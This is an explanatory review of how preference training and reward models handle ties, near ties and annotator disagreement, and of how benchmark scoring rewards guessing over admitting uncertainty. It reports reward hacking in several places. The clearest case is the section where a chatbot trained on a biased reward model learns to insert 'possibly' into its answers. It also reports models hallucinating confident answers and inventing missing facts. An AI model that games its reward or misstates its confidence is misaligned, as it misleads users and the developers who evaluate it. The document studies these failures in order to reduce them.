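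Liu and colleagues then trained one model with tie labels and another with ordinary DPO on the original winners. The advantage of tie labels grew with the share of tied pairs in the training data and was largest when every pair was a tie. In DPO, all gaps start at zero, which is already the ideal gap for a tie, so training on ties alone should leave a model almost unchanged. The result for all-tied data therefore mostly shows that training on forced winners was worse than not training at all.

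*SoliReward* (2025) uses ties to train a reward model for AI-generated video. Its developers paired good videos with each other and trained the model to score them alike, which brought their scores closer together. They hoped to limit *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. If all good videos have similar scores, a video generator gains less from exaggerating a small feature that the reward model scores highly.

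### Weighting pairs by strength of preference

Annotators can also say how much better the chosen answer is. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 and turned the ratings into a *margin* m, a gap that the scores should exceed:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

When the scores are level, a margin of 3 raises the push from 0.5 to 0.95, so clear preferences have more influence. But a near tie with a margin of zero still gets a push of 0.5. A developer can weaken that push by multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, which leaves near ties with almost no effect.

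Early gains from margins were small. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers from "distinctly superior" to "negligibly better/unsure". Using the grades as margins raised a reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 60.8% to 61.7%. For Llama 2, margins helped most when the two answers were clearly different, so they did little for near ties.

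People are often inconsistent when they rate the strength of a preference on a scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) suggest asking annotators the easier question of which of two preference pairs has the clearer winner. Training then uses the score gap of the less clear pair as the margin for the clearer one.

The test used two versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from AI judges. In one version, every pair appeared equally often as the stronger of two pairs, so close pairs had as much influence as clear ones. The other version compared pairs at random, so clear pairs were the stronger more often and had more influence. The last column shows how often a larger reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

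| Training method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71% | – |
| Margin taken from the dataset's scores | 72% | 61% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 72% | 54% |
| Inferred margins, all pairs equally represented | 80% | 58% |
| Inferred margins, random comparisons | 71% | 62% |

Giving close pairs equal influence raised accuracy by almost 9 points, but the resulting model wrote worse answers than the one trained on random comparisons, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Accuracy rose on weak preferences but fell on strong ones. The researchers suspect that the model was fitting noise in the close pairs.

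Multiplying the loss did worse here than using margins, although Chittepu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite. The judge is also imperfect, since it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. The 1-point difference between the two best methods is within the experiment's error, but the 4-point difference between the two kinds of inferred margins is harder to attribute to error.

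### Looking for hidden ties

Most existing datasets have neither tie labels nor strength ratings, so some researchers try to work out which winners are arbitrary. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the model's own score gaps during training:

1. Train with ordinary DPO for a short time, so that the gaps start to mean something.
2. For each pair, compare the current gap with the recent average.
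3. If the gap strongly agrees with the label, treat the label as right. If it strongly disagrees, treat the label as reversed. If it is near the average, give more weight to a tie.
4. Combine the three treatments according to their weights. The first widens the gap, the second pushes it the other way and the third pulls it towards zero.

Across 57 combinations of models, datasets and tests, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average. The next-best method managed 55.5%.

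To test PLC-DPO on ties, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% when 30% of the pairs were replaced. This shows that PLC-DPO handles ties better than DPO does, though part of the rise may come from DPO getting worse.

It is much less clear that PLC-DPO can tell which pairs are ties. Cho and colleagues applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight on "tie" was 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were split and 0.100 when most called a tie. With thousands of pairs, these differences are statistically significant but too small to identify individual ties. Even on the exactly equal pairs, a model trained on the original data gave "tie" a weight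 of only 0.094, compared with 0.71 for "the label is right".

Removing the tie treatment from one small model lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversal treatment lowered it to 51.6%. So most of the benefit seems to come from handling reversed labels. That may also help with ties, because mixing a label with its reverse makes training favor one response over the other less strongly.

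The tie weight may be low because it depends on the model's gap being near average. Chen and colleagues found that a model can have very large gaps on pairs that are practically tied, so a method that looks for ties among the small gaps will miss those pairs.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with noisy labels by adding many more of them. An AI judge labels many pairs and people label a few. The method measures how differently the two sets of labels would change the model, then sets how far to correct for the AI judge's bias. A full correction removes the bias but adds noise from the small set of human labels, so the method often applies only a partial correction.

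In a simulation with 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels, the researchers split the test pairs into an easy half with large score gaps and a hard half with small ones. When the AI judge was fairly accurate, ABC-Align beat the methods that relied on human labels or fully corrected for bias, mostly in the hard half. That makes sense because noise from 50 labels matters most when the true gap is small.

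Accuracy over all pairs also improved on real data. ABC-Align reached 77% when trained with the dataset's own labels on 1% of the pairs and simulated AI labels on the rest, made by reversing 20% of the dataset's labels for those pairs. Training on the 1% alone reached 64%.

The simulation assumed that one answer in every pair was better, as determined by a formula, so it did not test the method on true ties or on disagreements about what makes an answer good.

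### Indifference and disagreement

All the tie methods treat a pair with no clear winner as two equally good answers. That works for the two replies about running, but a vote can also be even because annotators prefer different answers. The votes in MultiPref suggest that disagreement is the more common reason. Of its 10,461 pairs, annotators were unanimous on 4,413 and split on 4,774, while a majority called a tie on only 1,274.

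*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples from each of two datasets to find out why annotators disagree. The annotators differed over answer length, formatting, matters of taste, whether the model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Few of these disagreements are mistakes that a more careful annotator would avoid.

Suppose people ask a chatbot how to boil an egg. Half want two sentences and half want a full guide with timings, and each person is satisfied only by the kind of answer they want. A model that always gives the same kind satisfies 50% of them, but one that learned to recognise what each person wants could satisfy nearly all of them. Labelling the two answers "equally good" trains the model to ignore the difference between them, even though it needs that difference to choose the right answer for each person.

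In Chen and colleagues' formula, a 50–50 preference label leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. If the model wrote full guides 80% of the time before training, it would keep doing so rather than alternate between guides and two-sentence answers, and people who want the short answer would usually be disappointed.

The mistake could be more serious with refusals. If half the annotators think a request is dangerous and half think it is harmless, labeling the two responses "equally good" trains the model as if it didn't matter whether it helps. But both groups think it matters, and helping with a dangerous request may do far more harm than refusing a harmless one. The developer should set a policy for such cases that the annotators can apply.

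*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's preferences but is missing from the training data, such as what the annotator wanted the answer for. Its remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Both egg answers would have a wide range, because some people love each one and others don't. The two running replies would have narrow ranges around nearly the same score.

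A developer can also detect splits more directly by giving annotators a tie option and asking several of them about the same pair. Suppose ten people judge a pair and divide 5–5, with nobody calling a tie. If the answers were equally good, and annotators called such pairs ties half the time, as Chen and colleagues assumed, ten votes without a tie would occur about once in 1,000 cases, so the pair is almost certainly a real split. Without the tie option, ten undecided people choosing at random could easily produce the same 5–5 result.

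Extra labels cost money, but only some pairs need them. Collecting ten labels on 5% of the pairs and one on each of the rest takes 45% more labels than collecting one on every pair. The developer could collect the extra labels on pairs that the first annotator called a tie or that existing reward models rank differently. Pairs that most annotators call a tie can be used in training as ties. When annotators prefer different answers, the developer could record who prefers which answer and why, then train the model to follow the user's stated wishes, or to ask when those wishes are unclear.

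## Reward-model scores for equally good answers

The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers, including Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave "Novak Djokovic" a score of −1.3 and "Robert Farah" a score of −19.3. It gave "Jack Sock", who did not win a title that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

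*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that reward models are *oversensitive*, meaning they give different scores to equally good answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 18-point gap means people would prefer "Djokovic" to "Farah" by odds of about 66 million to 1. Farah's doubles partner, Juan Sebastián Cabal, received a score 3.9 points higher than Farah's, although they won the same title together. Gaps like these can come from annotators' arbitrary choices between equally reasonable answers (rating indeterminacy) or from imperfect training.

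### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested for this problem in a benchmark with six parts. In five of them, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The sixth, Ties, has 102 prompts with many wrong answers and often several right ones, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It makes two checks on each prompt:

- Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one.
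- The gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

Suppose a reward model gives red 5, green 4, violet 3 and brown, the wrong answer, 0.5. The gap between violet and brown is 2.5 and the spread from red to violet is 2, so the model passes both checks. If brown scored 1.5, the gap would be only 1.5 and the model would fail the second check. Skywork V1's Wimbledon scores fail both.

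The first check counts for 60% of the Ties score and the second for 40%, according to Viswanathan and colleagues. In their tests, Skywork V1 passed the first check on 99% of the prompts but the second on only 52%. The second check is fairly lenient, since it accepts a meaningless 2-point gap between red and violet.

The two papers give different weights for Ties in the benchmark's total. Viswanathan and colleagues say it is one sixteenth, but Malik and colleagues describe the total as an unweighted average of the six parts, which makes it one sixth. Their published results confirm this, because the leading model's six scores average 84.1, its listed total.

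Ties scores predict less well than total scores how useful a reward model is for picking the best of 16 answers. Malik and colleagues suggest that their tasks didn't test the skill that Ties measures. Oversensitivity also does little harm when the model only has to pick one answer, because if every right answer outscores every wrong one, the top answer is right whatever the gaps between scores. Those gaps matter more when the scores are used for training.

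### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures that use a *tolerance*, the largest score gap that still counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than the tolerance. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other.

These are the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, for the Wimbledon prompt:

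| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

Six right answers and two wrong ones make 12 pairs in which one answer is better. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM scores the right answer clearly higher in 7 of them, so its discriminative ability is 58%. In the other 16 pairs, the answers are equally good or equally bad, but only 3 of these pairs have scores within 0.008 of each other, so its specificity is 19%. Raising the tolerance to 0.02 increases specificity to 50% but reduces discriminative ability to 33%.

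### Why a tolerance may not be enough

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be very oversensitive. In the simplest version of the proof by Viswanathan and colleagues, every answer is either right or wrong, and right answers score one unit more than wrong ones on average. Each score has an error of up to half a unit in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Every right answer therefore outscores every wrong one. For a tolerance t between 0 and 1:

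discriminative ability = 1 − t²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − t)²

average of the two = 1/2 + t − 3t²/4

With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 100% and specificity is 0%, for an average of 50%. The highest average possible with raw scores is 5/6, or 83%, at t = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%.

*Discretizing* the scores, or replacing them with a few fixed levels, removes the limit. In this case, a cutoff halfway between the two average scores would give every right answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0, so both measures would be 100%.

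The figure of 5/6 depends heavily on the assumed errors, which are just large enough to fill the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. If the errors were half as large, a tolerance of half a unit would separate the two kinds of pairs perfectly, and discretizing would add nothing. If the errors follow a bell curve, the halfway cutoff still beats every tolerance below one unit, but sometimes by only about one percentage point. The proof also assumes that the developer knows where to put the cutoff.

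### Grouping answers by repeated scoring

In practice the developer doesn't know the right cutoff, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which answers belong together:

1. Take several answers to the same prompt and score each one.
2. Score each answer four more times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units each time. The variation in the scores is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.
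3. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen amount, such as 10 points.
4. Form groups in which every pair passes a chosen probability, such as 80%.
5. Rank the groups by average score, and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward.

The method works with an existing reward model and makes training about 15% slower. The researchers used only 13 handwritten prompts to choose the settings for each reward model, a small sample given that these settings determine what counts as a tie.

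The table shows the effect on the Ties prompts with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's score range. The last column is the benchmark's own Ties score.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99% → 97% | 42% → 53% | 80 → 70 |
| Skywork V2 | 98% → 96% | 45% → 50% | 71 → 57 |
| GRM | 97% → 83% | 41% → 79% | 68 → 45 |
| ArmoRM | 93% → 85% | 35% → 56% | 49 → 44 |

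Grouping improved the average of the two new measures for all four models, but it lowered all four Ties scores. The benchmark's first check requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one, so a model fails it if even one wrong answer is in the same group as a right one.

Grouping also can't fix a bad ranking. If Skywork V1's repeated scores for the Wimbledon answers barely varied, its 10-point setting would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group, and Cabal and Farah in a lower group with the two wrong answers.

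### How a chatbot learns to exploit a meaningless gap

Training can turn a small gap in scores into a large effect. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The method subtracts the average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

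Suppose a chatbot writes eight correct answers. Four are plain and score 2.0, while four contain words like "possibly" and score 2.1. Subtracting the average (2.05) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.05) gives the plain answers −1 and the hedged ones +1. These values would be the same if the hedged answers had scored 4.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

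If two of the eight answers were wrong and scored 0, the difference between hedged and plain answers would shrink from 2 to about 0.11. So the push towards hedging is strongest on prompts that the chatbot already answers correctly, where it has nothing useful left to learn.

Unlike random errors, a preference for hedging doesn't cancel out over many prompts, and adding "possibly" is easier than solving a harder problem.

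Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by building a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct and the label favoured the hedged one. They then used the reward model to train a chatbot.

The chatbot's answers became more accurate at first, then less accurate as it hedged more. When asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of, it eventually replied "You could be a Casino possibly" and added "possibly" to its reasons as well. A chatbot trained on grouped scores hedged less and settled on a sensible answer. A simpler remedy, cutting off extreme scores, worked well when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data but failed badly at 20%.

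The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the four existing reward models. They ran 24 comparisons, each with three training runs on raw scores and three on grouped scores. Training on grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and worse by that much in none.

The lack of clear losses is less reassuring than it seems, because one failed run in three makes the standard deviation very large. In one comparison using Skywork V2, grouping lowered the average score on a mathematics test from 51.6% to 33.4%, but this didn't count as a loss because the standard deviation was 28 points.

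The largest gains came with a weak reward model. Under the same settings, grouping raised the mathematics score from 20.8% to 45.1% with ArmoRM, but only from 51.9% to 52.6% with Skywork V1. The chatbot had scored 47.2% before this training, so training with ArmoRM lowered its mathematics score even with grouping.

### The case for fine-grained scores

Grouping discards real differences along with meaningless ones. If all eight answers to a prompt fall into one group, the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO, even if one answer is slightly clearer than the rest. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow learning and limit how good the chatbot becomes. They also cite an earlier argument that a reward model's scores must vary enough to give training a useful signal. They reply that variation helps only when it comes from differences in quality.

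*IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) provides some evidence for finer scores. Its reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it, so the score can change from one attempt to the next. With one score per answer, the largest version gave tied scores in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons. Averaging eight scores per answer cut ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%.

That gain doesn't show that the finer differences carried information. If the benchmarks counted ties as errors, tossing a coin to settle the ties that averaging removed would have raised accuracy by about 3.9 points, almost as much as the actual gain of 4.2 points.

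Another experiment by Song and colleagues shows the drawback of caution more directly. They trained one version of their reward model with a stricter rule, which gave a positive reward only if the gap between the preferred and rejected answers held up after allowing for uncertainty. The stricter rule was more robust but gave positive rewards much less often, and a simpler rule that compared each score with the other answer's average worked better.

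Some of the other results favour ignoring small differences. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the training data left out pairs in which annotators found one answer only slightly better. When the model was instead rewarded for making the gaps between scores as large as possible, the gaps kept growing until training collapsed.

Small real differences and small meaningless ones look the same in the scores. If 52.5% of people prefer the clearer of two explanations, the correct gap is 0.1, the same as the gap for hedging in the example above. To tell real differences from meaningless ones, a developer could show people pairs of answers that differ only in hedging and let them call a tie. If most people do, the reward model should give the two answers the same score.

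### Reward models that also give a variance

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so it can represent disagreement only by giving two answers closer scores. The short and long answers about boiling an egg would get equal scores, as would two interchangeable replies.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a reward model to give each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s, which shows how widely opinions of the answer vary. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then:

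Φ[(rA − rB) / √(sA² + sB²)]

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose A's score averages 2 and B's averages 1. Then 92% of people prefer A if both scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 59% do if both have a standard deviation of 3.

But preference pairs alone can't determine both the average and the standard deviation of each answer's score. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so no number of extra pairs would show which values are right. *Distributional Preference Learning*, which also gives each answer a range of scores, has the same problem when it uses an average and a variance.

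Fang and colleagues solve this by labeling individual answers according to whether they pass a low quality threshold and whether they pass a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above its average, so its average and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances were 69% and 31%, the average would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2 because opinions vary more.

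On four datasets in which people's preferences diverge, the method improved both reward models and the chatbots trained with them. However, the coarse labels came from other reward models or AI judges. If those models are oversensitive or share a bias, the new model's estimates may be wrong too.

This variance also differs from the one used for grouping. Repeated scoring with parts of the network switched off estimates the reward model's uncertainty, while this method is meant to estimate how much people disagree. The model's uncertainty can be low even when it predicts that people will disagree about an answer.

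### Counting ties in accuracy

How a benchmark counts ties can change which reward model looks best. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models on 8,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. Most pairs differ in one property, such as the order of the frames, and the altered or weaker video should score lower. Human raters agreed with the intended answer 96% of the time in a check of 360 pairs.

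The main results count a tie as wrong. Many other benchmarks leave ties out, so the researchers also calculated accuracy that way:

| Reward model | Ties | Accuracy, ties wrong (rank) | Accuracy, ties left out (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1) | 73.6% (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2) | 69.7% (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% (3) | 69.8% (4) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% (4) | 69.5% (6) |
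| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5) | 70.3% (3) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6) | 67.5% (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7) | 71.3% (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8) | 64.8% (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9) | 50.7% (9) |

VisionReward rises from seventh to second when ties are left out, while PickScore falls from second to fifth. A third option is to count a tie as half right, which is what guessing would earn on average. Malik and colleagues do something similar for AI judges, which often give several answers the same rating. With half credit for ties, VisionReward would come sixth with about 68.5%, and only about 1.2 points would separate second place from sixth.

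Many of these ties come from coarse scoring. LiFT uses only ten different scores and gave 40% of the videos the same one, while PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, to score videos with a single digit, it gave both videos the same score in about half the pairs. Averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, reduced ties to under 1%.

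Ties can still be informative, since VisionReward tied more often where its verdicts were worse. It tied on about 42% of the pairs with shuffled frames and was right on less than half of the rest. On pairs where one video came from a much smaller generator, it tied on only about 3% and was right on 89% of the rest. Leaving ties out measures its accuracy only on the 79% of pairs for which it gave a verdict, so a benchmark that does this should also report the coverage.

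Li and colleagues count ties as wrong, which is reasonable because people can see the difference between the videos. The same rule would be wrong for two correct answers about Wimbledon, which should tie, so any clear preference between them is an error.

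## Developers' conduct rules and the incentive to guess

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. Both companies want their models to admit uncertainty, but neither sets a level of uncertainty at which a model should withhold a verdict.

### What the companies ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's rule of thumb that year was that a model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. A campaign deciding where to send its volunteers would act differently on a 74% chance than on a 99% chance, so the model should say which it is.

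In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Who is ahead?" can have an unsupported premise, because it assumes that the evidence shows a leader.

Users can override some of these rules. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the levels of authority in the February 2025 version of the spec. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, which the context of a conversation could override. "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" were one level higher, so users could override them only with explicit instructions.

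The honesty standards in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, include calibration, which means that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also warns against "epistemic cowardice" (giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy). It treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty. On political topics, it wants Claude to be even-handed and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus.

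Even-handedness applies to opinions, and the size of a poll lead is a fact. A model that called a 12-point lead "close" to seem fair would be reporting a near tie that doesn't exist.

Models from different companies can give opposite answers to questions of value. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compared twelve models on trade-offs with no objectively correct answer. One question was whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favoured lower prices, while GPT-4.1's emphasised profitability.

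### A request for one answer

Suppose a user pastes in the imaginary poll with A on 48% and B on 46%, and writes, "Who is ahead? One answer, no hedging."

Under OpenAI's 2025 levels, this request overrides the guideline on uncertainty, so the model should drop its caveats. The rule against lying still applies, because the user asked only for a short answer. A user who has read the numbers will probably take a bare "A" as a best guess, which is accurate, but one who hasn't may be misled into taking it as a finding, which the poll doesn't support. Anthropic's calibration standard raises the same problem, since a model can convey too much confidence by leaving something out.

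"It's too close to call" fits the request better than it may seem to. It is a single answer, and the model can state it flatly because the poll clearly fails to show a leader. The model could also add the guess:

> It's too close to call. If you want a guess, A.

If A had a 12-point lead, the same reply would be evasive, and the model should just name A.

The rules don't specify how likely A has to be before a model may simply answer "A". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI gives only a vague ranking, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Many policies fit that ranking. If a right answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the penalty for a wrong answer could be 0.1 points or 9 points. With a 0.1-point penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than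 9% sure, but with a 9-point penalty, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

Both companies also acknowledge that their models may not follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems, and introduces tests to measure how well models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

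### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

One reason for the gap may be the way developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. The argument has four steps:

1. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
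2. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than withholding.
3. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model.
4. Over time, this selects models that guess.

The incentive to guess is especially strong for near ties. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but a model that picks at random between two possible answers earns half a point on average.

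Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges to score answers out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give each model's score per 100 questions.

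| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score, errors cost nothing | Score, errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini withheld an answer on just 1.5% of the questions and had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower score in the first test came from withholding more answers, not from having less knowledge.

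Developers can resist the incentive to guess, which limits the argument. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its SimpleQA accuracy.

Right-or-wrong scoring can also affect a model directly when developers use it as the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often make calibration worse because they don't penalise guessing. To fix this, the paper proposes having the model state its confidence along with its answer, and including a *Brier score* in the reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

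Suppose a model names A as the leader and has a 74% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 74%, its average Brier penalty is 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74², or about 0.19. If it claims to be certain, the average penalty rises to 0.26, so the model does better by reporting its confidence honestly. In tests, the method improved both accuracy and calibration. It produces the probability that a rule for withholding requires, though it doesn't teach a model to withhold.

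### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing benchmarks but tell the model what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark should therefore set the penalty at:

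L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should withhold. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with the loss from withholding, c, equal to 1 − t.

The imaginary poll falls almost exactly on the line. Naming A with a 74% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.74 − 0.26 × 3 = −0.04, so the model should narrowly withhold. With the usual polling bias included, A's chance is 63% and the expected score drops to −0.48. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. That would lower the bar to 67%, and A would clear it if sampling were the only source of error.)

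In February 2026, the researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the scoring rule to each question, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models withheld more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. At the 75% threshold, this means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers each model gave were right.

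The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and withholds an answer if they don't. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a scoring rule. The error rates were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
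| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented more wrong answers than it lost right ones for every model, and by a factor of four for GPT-5. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still show all four getting worse. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. (With no penalty, the model used its second look to pick the better answer instead of withholding.)

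Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in stating the penalty in the question. Real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks who is ahead in a poll doesn't add that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model has to judge the stakes for itself. The scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer, which leaves out "A is slightly more likely to be ahead", a reply that may be the most useful one for a near tie.

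### AbstentionBench

A benchmark can also include questions for which withholding is the right answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, along with others that a model should answer. They sorted the datasets into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
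- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background given lacks a necessary fact.
- It is unclear what the user wants to know.

For example, a dog owner says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems.

The main measure is *recall*, which is how often the model withholds an answer when it should. An AI judge decides whether a reply counts as withholding, which can include expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the researchers also checked how often withholding was appropriate when models did it. It usually was, so the models' main fault was answering too often.

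Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models their developers had started from. Most surprisingly, *reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, lowered recall by 24% on average, and recall fell even on mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length made its answers more accurate but did not make it better at withholding them, and made it worse on one dataset.

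The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were still definite. Some invented the missing fact and continued. Xu's fact-checking models likewise gave some one-sided verdicts just after listing opposing evidence.

The developers of the Tülu 3 family of models released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Withholding generally improved while the models learned from example answers and preference pairs, but it got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. This fits the argument about right-or-wrong scoring, though the researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

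All of these models are now old. The newest commercial ones in the test were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 also answered too readily, as did the newer models in Xu's study. Instructions helped both older and newer models. Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that described when to withhold, and the 2026 models withheld more when the question stated a higher threshold.

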